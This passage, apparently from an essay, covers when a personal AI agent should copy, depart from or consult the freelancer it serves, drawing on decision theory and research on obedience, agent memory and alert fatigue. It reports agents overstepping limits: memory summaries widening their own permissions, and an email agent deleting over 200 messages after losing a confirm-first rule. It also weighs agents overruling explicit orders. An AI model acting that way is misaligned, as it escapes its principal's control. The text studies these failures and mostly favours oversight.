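- Asking beats departing when $(1-p)L > c$.

Mara would quote 40 hours for the job that needs 50. At 60 euros an hour, quoting 50 would earn her another 600 euros. But if she is giving away the ten hours on purpose, the higher price might drive off the client and cost her the whole 2,400-euro fee. Asking her would take five minutes of her time, which is worth 5 euros.

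Now suppose the agent predicts that she would misspell a client's name in an email. Correcting it saves her a small embarrassment, worth perhaps 2 euros. But the spelling might be a private joke, in which case correcting it costs her 50 cents.

| | Raising the quote | Correcting the name |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if she would endorse it, $G$ | €600 | €2 |
| Loss if she wouldn't, $L$ | €2,400 | €0.50 |
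| Cost of asking, $c$ | €5 | €5 |
| Departing beats copying if $p$ is above | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Asking beats copying if $p$ is above | 0.008 | Never |
| Asking beats departing if $p$ is below | 0.998 | Never |

The agent should ask about the quote unless it is almost certain of the answer. It should never ask about the name, and should correct it once $p$ exceeds 0.2. Asking can be best only if $c$ is less than $GL/(G+L)$, a threshold of 480 euros for the quote and 40 cents for the name.

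Asking also spares the agent a difficult judgment about how people plan. Given a calendar entry, the probability that Mara had misjudged her hours was either 0.82 or 0.56, depending on that judgment. If she would endorse the higher quote whenever she had misjudged the job, departing without asking gains 60 euros on average at 0.82 but loses 720 at 0.56. Asking is worth 487 euros at 0.82 and 331 at 0.56, so it is sensible in either case.

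The results depend heavily on $L$, so whoever estimates it decides how cautious the agent is. The figure of 2,400 euros is close to the worst case. If a higher price had only a one in four chance of losing the client, $L$ would be 600 euros and departing would beat copying once $p$ passed 0.5.

### When Mara's answer may be wrong

Mara can give an answer that she would later disown. Let $q$ be the probability that her answer matches what she would endorse on reflection. If the agent departs when she says yes and copies when she says no, asking is worth

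$$V_{\text{ask}} = pqG - (1-p)(1-q)L - c$$

For the quote, with $p$ at 0.5, asking beats copying only if $q$ is above about 0.80. When the agent starts with even odds, the probability that it should depart after hearing yes is $q$, and it should raise the quote only if that probability is above 0.8. The cost of asking raises the threshold for $q$ slightly.

The timing of a question therefore matters. If Mara's answers are right 95% of the time in the morning and 70% at midnight, asking her the same question gains 220 euros in the morning and loses 155 euros at midnight. At midnight, the agent should usually tell the client that a quote will follow tomorrow, then ask Mara in the morning.

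The direction of her errors also matters, and a single $q$ doesn't capture it. If she says yes to everything without reading, asking has the same result as departing and costs another 5 euros, for an average loss of 905. If she is tired and says no to everything, the agent keeps to her habits and she loses only the 5 euros spent on asking.

### From LookOut to language models

The rule goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which describes a Microsoft research system called LookOut. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If it was in the middle, LookOut asked the user, and if it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

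Horvitz derived the boundaries by giving a value to each outcome, such as acting when the user wanted help or not acting when they wanted it. The expected value of each option is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants help, and the best option changes where the lines cross. The lines for acting and not acting cross at $L/(G+L)$. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two boundaries directly.

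Horvitz also let the boundaries change with the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer before it acts. Inaction does more harm when the user is in a hurry. When the system is uncertain, he recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly, so LookOut showed the whole week when it couldn't identify the day. Mara's agent could likewise send a client the list of tasks and leave out the price.

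LookOut's errors did little harm, since the worst result was usually an unwanted window, and it accepted the user's answer as correct. Its designers also had to train a classifier for one narrow goal, starting with about 1,000 messages. A language model can consider many possible goals without special training, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use one to do the calculation. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it might ask, it predicts the possible answers and how much better its final choice would be after each. It subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's expected improvement, then asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

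The usual alternative is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level. An agent that was 90% confident about both Mara's quote and the misspelt name would then ask about both or neither. Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, with several different penalties for asking a question. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. These results show that a model can weigh the penalty for asking against the stakes. But every task had a correct answer or a known score, so the results don't show whether a model can estimate how likely Mara is to endorse a change to one of her habits.

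### When inferring beats obeying

The agent could also overrule Mara's answer, or an order she has given, when it thinks she is mistaken. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when this would help. In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take an action. The person knows what they value but sometimes gives a poor order. One robot always obeys. Another uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person values, then takes whichever action scores best. The advantage of the second robot is

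$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,[\,R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{person's order})\,]$$

where $R$ is the value of an action to the person. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's assumptions are correct and it makes the best use of the evidence, $\Delta$ is never negative. Obeying is always one of its options, so it departs only when it expects to do better. They also proved that constant obedience is best only if the person never gives a poor order. The more often the person errs, the more the robot can eventually gain, although it learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

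The gain comes from averaging out noise, as it does with Goldberg's equations. So the result supports overruling Mara's occasional odd quote, but not her regular underquotes, which this robot would mistake for a preference.

A wrong model of the person can reverse the result. The robot scores each action as a weighted sum of its features, such as price or delivery date, and estimates the weights from the person's orders. Suppose Mara can charge 2,400, 2,700 or 3,000 euros, and her agent considers only income. If she values income, the highest price scores best, and if she dislikes it, the lowest does. No weight makes 2,700 the best choice, so when she orders that price, the agent treats it as a mistake and overrules her. She was balancing her income against the risk that the client would refuse, and the agent's model left out that risk.

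In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made robots more obedient, and these robots still ended up with the full advantage over the one that always obeyed. A developer who isn't sure whether Mara cares about something should therefore include it as a feature.

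The researchers also proposed a test for missing features. The robot first obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulations. Each time, it checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to choose the same action. With their preferred estimation method, it almost always should, unless no set of weights can explain the order. If the robot often disagrees with the orders, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when they weren't.

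The test can't detect a consistent mistake that looks like a preference. If the agent's model of Mara includes a preference for low prices, it can fit every underquote she has sent and will easily pass the test. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are unreliable.

Under the decision rule, overconfidence can lead the agent to depart at a loss. If it puts $p$ at 0.9 for the higher quote, it expects to gain 300 euros by departing without asking. If the true value is 0.6, it loses 600 euros on average. The agent won't discover from its own calculation that its estimate is too high, which is another reason to ask when $L$ is large.

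### Questions that pay off later

A question may be worth asking if the answer applies to many emails, even when it wouldn't be for just one. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a preference that carries a penalty of 0.15 to ask about and improves each task that uses it by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current task calculates a net loss of 0.10 from asking, so it never asks, however often the preference comes up. Over four uses, the answer adds 0.20, which is more than the penalty.

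They value a missing preference $m$ by adding up its expected benefit over future tasks:

$$\text{Value of } m = \mathbb{E}\,[\,g_1 + g_2 + \cdots + g_n\,] - C$$

Here $n$ is the number of remaining tasks, $g_i$ is how much knowing the preference improves the $i$-th task, and $C$ is the burden of asking, including the risk of disclosing something private.

In the example of the misspelt name, with $p$ at 0.5, correcting the name without asking is worth 75 cents on average, and knowing what Mara wants would raise this to 1 euro. Asking costs 5 euros, so a gain of 25 cents doesn't justify it for one name. But if she can tell the agent whether to correct misspelt names in general, the gains cover the cost of asking after 20 such names.

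Wang and colleagues tested their method on invented users who each had 27 preferences, about half of them hidden at first. The agent made choices for these users, such as flights, restaurants and meeting times. The table shows averages for 180 users over ten tasks, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions.

| What the agent asked about | Questions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6.29 |
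| Everything | 13.5 | 4.92 |
| Whatever helped the present task enough | 2.0 | 6.66 |
| Whatever future tasks would repay | 3.7 | 6.76 |
| Best choice, with the answers and future tasks known | 2.1 | 7.06 |

Asking about everything was worse than asking nothing. The agent that looked ahead to future tasks did slightly better overall than one that considered only the present task, but the difference could be due to chance. Over 20 tasks, 34.4% of the preferences worth learning were worth it only because they would be used repeatedly. The agent that looked ahead learned 80.3% of these, while the other agent learned 5.1%. As the theory predicts, looking ahead helped more for users who had these preferences, and the difference for them was significant.

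It also asked too much. The agent that knew the future learned only 44.9% of these preferences, and it never needed to ask about one before the first task that used it. So Mara's agent doesn't need to start with a long questionnaire. It can wait until the next charity writes, then ask about charities in general instead of about that one job.

Real people would probably be harder to question than the invented users, who gave exact answers that never changed, equivalent to setting $q$ at 1. The only language model tested was a small one, Qwen3-8B, and its forecasts of which tasks would come next were no more useful than assuming all kinds were equally likely. For Mara, past frequency may be a good enough guide. She quotes for jobs every week, so the benefit of asking how she counts revisions will soon outweigh the effort of answering.

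### The checks in order

An agent can't put reliable figures on every email, but it can go through the same considerations in order. If it has no reliable prediction of what Mara would do, there is nothing to copy and it should ask. Otherwise it can make seven checks:

1. Is the choice about style or substance? If it concerns only her wording or her sign-off, the agent copies her and corrects obvious slips. Tone counts as substance if it could change what the client does.
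2. What is at stake? If neither a good departure nor a bad one would make much difference, a question is a waste of her time.
3. Can she undo it? The agent should prefer a departure that she can reverse, such as saving a draft instead of sending it.
4. Who else does it affect? A client who plans a launch around a promised date also bears the cost of a mistake. The agent should count that cost, and ask before it commits someone else to a change.
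5. What suggests that she would endorse it? Apologies, complaints about overruns and earlier corrections all count. The agent's own opinion of what is sensible does not.
6. Has she given a standing instruction? If she has already said what to do in such cases, the agent follows that instead of its own estimate.
7. Has she given an explicit order about this case? If so, the agent may point out a fact she has missed, but it normally does as she says.

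How easily an action can be undone can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose an unused subscription costs Mara 180 euros a year. If she can restart it with 5 euros' worth of trouble, cancelling is better than keeping it once $p$ exceeds 0.03. If cancelling would delete client files worth 2,000 euros to her, $p$ has to exceed 0.92, and the agent should ask first.

The same checks apply to the furious midnight reply. Sending it could end a business relationship and can't be undone, while holding it until morning only delays it. Mara has apologised for seven of nine such replies, which suggests she would usually endorse a delay. If the client's insult arrives while she is asleep, the agent should hold the reply its model predicts and let her decide in the morning whether to send it.

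If she is awake and orders the agent to send the reply, the agent should remind her once and then send it, even if its estimate favours holding it. Suppose that keeping the client is worth 1,000 euros and an unwanted delay costs 50. By the rule, the agent should hold the reply if there is even a 5% chance that she would endorse holding it. An agent that reasoned this way could disobey almost any order. Its figures may also leave out something she cares about, such as not having to put up with insults, and Milli and colleagues showed how such an omission makes a robot disobey too readily.

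A standing instruction can change this if Mara meant it for such moments. If she said one morning, "Hold anything I write to a client after ten, even if I tell you to send it", her midnight order is the case she had in mind. The agent can hold the reply until eight because she gave it that authority, not because it calculates that she is wrong. The instruction should be narrow, and she should be able to change it on any ordinary morning. At midnight, she can still overrule the agent by sending the message herself from her mail program.

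### How permission to act widens

Standing instructions save questions, but the permission they give the agent can grow without anyone deciding that it should. A badly designed button is the simplest way this happens. When an agent wants to email a financial report, many systems offer only "Allow" or "Always Allow". *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) points out that choosing "Always Allow" silently authorises all future emails, whatever the recipient or attachment.

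A permission can also outlast the reasons for it. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines cases where an agent doesn't ask again because it already has a legitimate approval, even though changed circumstances have given the action a different meaning. For example, Mara might let her agent accept any job under 500 euros during a quiet winter, but the same permission could fill her weekends with work in a busy June.

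Over longer use, ordinary conversation can have this effect. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, simulated everyday 24-turn conversations between a user and a personal agent, with no attacker. They scored the changes in the agent's long-term memory for weaker confirmation requirements, wider use of tools and more unsupervised action. Across four models, the routine conversations scored between 3.9 and 6.7, where higher is worse, and the same conversations with one malicious instruction added scored between 3.7 and 7.1. The agents had turned passing requests into permanent defaults. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, give the example of a preference for fast checkout that gradually becomes permission to skip confirming a purchase.

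Summarising makes this worse because it tends to keep a claim and drop its limits. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of condensing an agent's history with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some stored memories implied more authority than their source had given. Mara's "no deposit from this charity" could become "charities pay no deposit", and later "Mara doesn't ask for deposits". If each update had a 5% chance of dropping a given limit, the chance of losing that limit within 20 updates would be 64%.

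Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, traced such errors to the actions that followed. One model kept a record of who could do what in an organisation, and another used that record to act on requests. In one example, a buyer had permission to order lunches and coffee from a caterer, until a manager narrowed it to lunches. An accounting entry then listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The entry gave nobody any permission, but the first model added refreshments to what the buyer could order, and the second model placed the order.

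False permissions of this kind covered up to 45.4% of the unauthorised requests. Once the record contained one, the acting model carried out the request in 99.0% of trials. The model was following its instructions correctly, so checking its behaviour at that point would have revealed nothing wrong. Restrictions can also disappear this way. Cerruti and colleagues cite a case from February 2026 in which software condensed an email agent's context and dropped its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent deleted more than 200 messages it was only supposed to review.

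The decision rule can widen the agent's permissions if the agent treats silence as approval. Suppose a certain kind of departure would cost Mara 100 euros if it were wrong, and she has endorsed four of the five that the agent asked her about. With $p$ at 0.8, the expected loss from not asking is 20 euros, which is more than the cost of a question, so the agent should keep asking. Now suppose it makes 20 such departures while she is on holiday and counts each one she doesn't object to as endorsed. Its estimate of $p$ rises to 24 out of 25, or 0.96. The expected loss falls to 4 euros, less than the cost of a question, so the agent stops asking even though Mara has told it nothing new.

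### Keeping permissions narrow

To prevent this, the agent should count only departures that Mara has considered. It also needs to record what each permission covers. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores each belief about a user with its evidence, the situations it applies to, and whether it is still current. For example, it can record that an order for oat milk applies to one delivery only, or that the user withdrew a liking for spicy food in message 61. It did better than other memory systems on two tests of personalised answers and tasks. Those tests concerned preferences, though, and mistakes about permission can do more harm.

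Keeping a structured record isn't enough to prevent unauthorised actions. In experiments by Cerruti and colleagues, models that updated structured records step by step allowed 27.7% of unauthorised actions on average, compared with 14.9% for models that updated free text. Models that wrote the record from the full history at once allowed about 1%. Rebuilding the record from the history after every three batches of messages cut the rate to 4.3%, although new errors could enter soon after a rebuild. Telling the model to record only permissions from authorised people improved results in purchasing and finance but worsened them in cybersecurity.

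Lu and colleagues rewrite the memory from the original log for each request, which should prevent errors from building up. But their model reads only as much of the log as fits in its context window, so with eight years of mail it could miss an instruction in the middle. Keeping Mara's permissions in a short, separate list, dated and in her own words, would be safer. The agent could read the list but not edit it.

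Ding and colleagues propose that permissions should be able to narrow over time but never silently widen again. Under that principle, the agent may conclude from Mara's complaint that it should stop accepting small jobs, but it needs her explicit agreement to accept larger ones. Permissions could also expire after a few months or when her circumstances change. Few systems offer such controls. Of the 435 works in the survey, only 72 deal with what authorises a stored item to affect an action, and 27 describe how to undo the effects of a bad item.

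Xu and colleagues tested a partial remedy in which a second model reviews every change to the agent's long-term memory and reverses the dangerous ones. It reduced their harm scores to almost zero but also rejected many harmless changes. That tradeoff is reasonable for permissions, because a wrongly accepted one might lose Mara a client, whereas the agent only has to ask her again if one is wrongly rejected.

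An agent may fail to follow an instruction even if it has stored it correctly. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) found that the best systems acted appropriately on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they successfully remembered. When a single failure would be serious, the developer should enforce the instruction with ordinary software instead of relying on the model's memory. If Mara wants no messages to reach clients after ten at night, the mail server can hold them all until morning, whatever the model has remembered or concluded.

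## How should the agent tell the person?

The agent should keep a list, visible to its principal, of every time it departs from what she would have done, but it should interrupt her only for the few departures that matter most. People heed each warning less when they receive many, and they often don't notice that they have stopped checking. When the agent flags a departure it has made or thinks it should make, the form and timing of the message affect whether she thinks about it.

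### Five forms of flag

| Form | When it fits | Example from Mara's work |
|---|---|---|
| A question before acting | A mistake would be costly, and she may know something the record doesn't show | The hours to quote for a website |
| Two drafts side by side | The choice turns on tone, which is easier to show than to describe | A reply to a rude client |
| A short delay before sending | She may soon see the matter differently, and waiting costs the recipient little | A message she writes at midnight |
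| A note after the act | She can easily undo it | An unused subscription |
| A periodic review | The same small decision keeps coming up | Revisions missing from her quotes |

A question delays the work, so the agent should ask it before building anything that depends on the answer. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes during long tasks. One version of the agent asked for confirmation only at the end. The other asked at points along the way, chosen by a model to minimise the expected total time, including the time to find an error and redo the work that followed it. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the checks along the way, and 81% of participants preferred them. The saving depends on how often an agent goes wrong, but Mara's agent should still ask about the hours before it writes a six-page proposal based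 on them.

Two drafts let Mara compare the reply she would probably write with the one the agent suggests. The order may sway her, so the agent can alternate which draft comes first and leave both unselected. A delay requires no action from her and gives her time to change her mind, but it doesn't suit a client who needs an answer tonight. A note works only if she reads it while she can still undo the act, so it should give the deadline for undoing it.

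The review can show Mara a pattern that a single flag can't, because one overrun looks like bad luck until she sees it in a list of twelve quotes, eleven of them too low. The review is also a better time for co-reasoning than midnight, because Mara isn't about to send anything. If she decides that her quotes should allow for revisions, the agent can record that as a standing instruction and stop raising the matter on each job.

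### What a flag should contain

Every flag should include what Mara would probably have done, what the agent proposes, the evidence, how confident the agent is, and how to overrule it. Without the predicted action, she can't tell whether the agent is imitating her or departing from what she would do. The evidence should be something she can check, such as her own time logs. Overruling the agent should take no more effort than agreeing with it.

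For a low quote, the agent could send this question in the morning:

> The quote for the bakery's website needs your decision. You would probably quote 40 hours (€2,400). The agent suggests 50 hours (€3,000) because your last five sites like this took 46 to 54 hours, and you quoted about 40 each time. The estimate of the hours is fairly reliable, but the agent can't tell from your records whether you keep the price low on purpose. You can send 40, send 50 or enter another figure.

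If a client's insult arrives while she is asleep, the agent can hold its reply and show her this at eight, above the two drafts:

> Jonas wrote at 23:10 and called your design amateurish. You would probably have replied that you will never work with him again. The agent suggests asking for the overdue payment and offering to discuss the design on Monday. In two years you have sent nine replies like the first draft and apologised for seven. You would probably regret this one too, but he has also paid late three times, and you may want to stop working with him. You can send either draft, edit one or write your own.

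The subscription needs only a note:

> The agent cancelled your font library, which costs €180 a year. You would probably have let it renew on Friday. You last opened it 14 months ago, and you cancelled two similar services after the agent asked about them, so you very probably want this one gone too. Your files are still there. You can tap here by 30 June to restart it at the same price.

The confidence in these messages is about whether Mara would endorse the change, which is separate from how well the agent predicts her. The agent could be almost certain that she would quote 40 hours and have no idea whether she means to. Counts are also less misleading than percentages when there are few cases. Writing "78%" instead of "seven of nine" would hide how little evidence there is, since with nine cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 45% and 94%.

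### Do people heed warnings?

Medicine has the longest record of measuring how people respond to warnings. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can usually override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) and found that clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that clinicians overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023.

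In the studies that checked, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of these clinicians' overrides appropriate. A common reason was that the patient had already taken the drug without harm. So we can't tell from the override rate alone whether people are ignoring good warnings or the software is producing bad ones. The same is true of the rate at which Mara dismisses flags.

Clinicians accept some alerts far more often than others. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about common painkillers, triggered by the patient's genes. Clinicians accepted 63% of the warnings overall, but only 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before. These figures imply that they accepted about 96% of the rest. Mara's habits are all like the painkiller the patient has taken before, since she has underquoted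 for eight years and is still in business. A general warning about underquoting would probably do little, so the flag should show what she has already lost through the habit, such as fifty unpaid hours over five jobs.

People who supervise AI agents show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to act, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Mara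 has. Still, such a large drop within one session suggests that her twentieth approval of the day means much less than her first.

Mara may not realise this herself. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) interviewed 12 people about their everyday use of AI and found that their oversight often lapsed without their noticing. A developer would therefore learn little by asking Mara whether she reads the drafts. But approving automatically isn't always neglect. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but also interrupted it more often, at 9% of steps instead of 5%. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving every step to intervening when something went wrong.

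### How many flags to send

The most useful numbers come from *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), which analysed about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given one. They became another 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Acceptance of six new reminders also didn't decline over the months after their introduction, so clinicians didn't simply get used to them.

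Suppose that Mara responds in the same way, and that she would accept a flag with probability $a$ if it came alone. If $n$ flags arrive together, the number she accepts is on average

$$A(n) = n \, a \, (0.7)^{\,n-1}$$

This is $1.40a$ for two flags, $1.47a$ for three and $1.37a$ for four. The third flag adds almost nothing, and the fourth reduces the total.

Flags also differ in value. If the flags already in the batch are worth $S$ in total when she accepts them, one more flag worth $v$ is an improvement only if

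$$0.7\,(S + v) > S, \quad \text{that is,} \quad v > \tfrac{3}{7}S$$

Suppose stopping the angry reply would save Mara a client worth 1,000 euros, the higher quote would earn her 600, and cancelling the subscription would save her 180. If the agent flags only one thing, she accepts it half the time. Flagging only the reply is therefore worth 500 euros on average, and adding the quote raises this to 560. Adding the subscription as well lowers it to 436, because it draws her attention away from the other two. So the agent should put the subscription in a list she can read when she likes.

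The 30% comes from comparing clinicians who received different numbers of reminders, so other differences between them could explain part of it. Ancker and colleagues also mention an earlier review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. The agent should therefore replace the 0.7 with an estimate from Mara's own responses once it has enough of them. Flags still compete for her attention, so the agent has to compare each new one with the others, not just decide whether it would be worth sending alone.

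An experiment supports sending fewer messages. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For about half of them, the adviser commented on every decision. For the others, it stayed silent on two of the first six, and they were told that it spoke only when its input would be beneficial. The researchers then measured how often people changed their answers to follow its advice on the last two decisions.

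| Participants' view of their own financial skill | Adviser always spoke | Adviser sometimes stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the adviser always spoke, the confident participants became less keen on advice, even though the advice was always sound. Silence prevented this decline but didn't make them keener than they had been at the start. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own view, but in their analysis that effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the gain from silence. The small fall among the less confident participants could be due to chance.

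Mara thinks of herself as an expert on quoting, so her agent should rarely comment on her quotes. She may want more comments on something new to her, such as selling abroad. But if she takes the agent's silence to mean that a quote is right, she will become more confident in her mistakes. Participants in the experiment had reason to think that silence meant something, although the experimenters chose the silent decisions at random. The agent can keep Mara from misreading its silence by listing the quotes it didn't check.

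Repeats are the easiest flags to remove. If Mara has turned down the higher quote for three websites in a row, she will learn from a fourth flag to dismiss the next one unread. The agent should instead ask her once, in the monthly review, whether she wants to hear about website quotes at all. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 106 papers, similarly recommends that agents mostly respond instead of interrupting and keep non-urgent interruptions to a minimum.

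She also needs to hear how earlier flags turned out. In the second experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), students talked with AI assistants that had different records of accuracy, but never learned whether the advice had been right. The assistants shifted the students' confidence by 43 to 46 percentage points, regardless of how accurate the assistants had been. In the first experiment, where students did get feedback, their reliance on accurate and inaccurate assistants diverged. A line such as "You quoted 50 hours for the bakery, and the job took 49" would give Mara some basis for trusting the next estimate or ignoring it.

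### Adding friction

A developer can also make a flag harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 123,914 prescriptions that software had flagged at a Shanghai hospital in 2024. Doctors could ignore the mildest warnings, which stopped 0.99% of the prescriptions they flagged. The next level required doctors to revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it, and stopped 54.2%. The strictest level required a revision and stopped 96.91%. Each level covered different errors, so some of the gap comes from the type of error rather than the strength of the warning. Doctors were far more willing to correct a dose than to reconsider whether the patient should have the drug.

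The middle level is the most promising for Mara's higher-stakes decisions, because it makes her think and still lets her decide. Her written reasons would also help the agent tell her mistakes from her preferences. The strictest level would take the decision away from her, so it is suitable only for actions she has asked the agent to block.

If the agent asks the person to justify her decisions, it should do so whether she accepts or rejects its suggestion, since asking only about rejections would push her towards agreeing. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave 129 students eight AI suggestions each for improving a proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to justify every choice in writing. Requiring a justification cut acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41% and didn't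 reduce acceptance of sound ones (81% without the requirement, 86% with it). Many of the justifications were superficial, however.

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people six deliberately awkward chatbots. One made users hold down four keys to read the answer, and another made them draft their own answer first. All six increased people's workload, the time they took, and their sense that the writing was their own. The extra effort helped people stay involved when it went into the task itself, but got in their way when it went into operating the interface. For a large job, Mara's agent could ask her to enter her own estimate before it shows its figure of 50 hours. This would take her a minute and keep the agent's figure from influencing hers.

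### The duty to warn in finance and law

Some professions already have rules for dealing with clients who want something unwise. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm that sells a product without advising on it must usually ask about the client's knowledge and experience of such investments. According to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the firm must warn the client if the product seems inappropriate. The client may then go ahead. Firms can skip this appropriateness test for simple products that the client asks for, much as Mara's agent can leave her sign-off alone.

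When a client insists on a purchase against a firm's advice, ESMA wants the firm to say clearly that the purchase doesn't suit the client and to explain the risks. The details may change because the EU's new rules for retail investors alter the appropriateness assessment, according to Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy*.

Standard warnings do little good, and repeating them can do harm. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reports in *Risk warnings for mainstream investments* that, in its tests, simply telling people their capital was at risk was often ineffective. Linklaters' *Risk warnings review sets out new framework for communicating investment risk* describes a review which found that similar warnings, repeated without context, can reduce both engagement and trust. A warning such as "This message may damage a business relationship", attached to every late email, would probably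 work no better.

Lawyers have a broader duty. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most American states have adapted, require a lawyer to give candid advice and explain matters well enough for the client to make informed decisions. The lawyer must then follow the client's decisions about the goals of the case, including whether to settle. The lawyer has more say over how to pursue those goals, may not help with a crime or fraud, and may withdraw if the client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant. The agent treats a midnight order in much the same way, reminding Mara once and then obeying.

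Both sets of rules assume that the client has decided something, but Mara hasn't when her copy predicts a reply while she is asleep. The appropriateness test also checks for a lack of knowledge and experience, which isn't Mara's problem. After eight years in business, she would pass any such test on quoting, but she still underquotes. Lawyers are supposed to bring independent judgment, and the copy learned its judgment from Mara, so the separate adviser that checks her hours is closer to a lawyer.

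Mara's agent also faces such decisions more often than an investor or litigant does. They face a few a year, and the agent may face several in a morning. A warning also protects the firm that gives it. A developer worried about blame for a lost client has the same reason to make the agent flag everything, even though Mara would then read less of what it flags.

### When the client thinks Mara wrote it

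Mara can read a flag, but her client sees only the message. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, propose "twin agents", which would answer colleagues on behalf of someone who is unavailable. A twin agent would draw on the person's knowledge and way of communicating, but should never impersonate the person or commit to actions for them. Andersson and Elmqvist treat a perfect imitation as a failure, although it is the goal for most copies. By their standard, Mara's agent fails whenever it sends a quote in her name that she hasn't approved.

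Their concern is that recipients can't judge how far to trust such an agent. Suppose it tells a client that Mara thinks the new website needs no blog, and the client finds this odd. Andersson and Elmqvist give three possible explanations:

- The agent's picture of Mara is incomplete or wrong, which they call a schema gap.
- The client doesn't know what Mara thinks about blogs, which they call an epistemic gap.
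- The language model has made something up, flattered the client or drifted from its role, which they call a model artifact.

The client can't tell from the message which of these possibilities is true. An agent that sometimes departs from its principal may also have correctly predicted that Mara would recommend a blog and deliberately written something else.

Andersson and Elmqvist argue that colleagues can't learn when a twin agent is likely to be wrong, because they have no independent access to the person's views. That seems too strong for Mara's clients, who can phone her and will find out whether she honours the price. But clients learn only if they check, and the students who got no feedback kept trusting poor assistants as much as good ones. Andersson and Elmqvist developed their argument by designing a simulated workplace and haven't yet tested it on people who use one.

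They suggest separating what the person actually said from what the agent inferred, naming the document behind a claim, and giving recipients an easy way to take their doubts to the person. Ease matters because questioning the agent can feel like questioning a colleague. A quote that goes out before Mara has seen it could end like this:

> Mara's agent wrote this message, and Mara hasn't read it yet. The delivery date comes from her calendar. The price is an estimate based on her past jobs, and she will confirm it by noon tomorrow. You can reach her directly by replying "Mara".

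If Mara reads a draft and chooses to send it, she can reasonably sign it, as she could sign a letter drafted by an assistant. This also eases the worry that a politer agent misrepresents its owner, because she has adopted the politeness as her own. If she approves twenty drafts at once without reading them, her signature means less, and those messages should carry the label too.

Clients can see from the label who wrote the message and whether the price is final. The label needn't include the 40 hours Mara would have quoted, because a client who saw that figure would ask for the lower price. The figure belongs in Mara's own list of departures.

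## How can one tell whether a departure helped the person or someone else?

The best way to tell is to randomize, in suitable cases, whether the agent copies its principal or departs, then compare the results and ask her about them weeks later. Her approval at the time is weaker evidence because she may not know which options the agent passed over, and the agent can gradually change the preferences by which she judges it. A departure may also serve someone else, such as a developer who earns a commission on what the agent buys or a seller who has paid for a higher place in its list. Or it may result from a tendency of the agent's language model that nobody chose.

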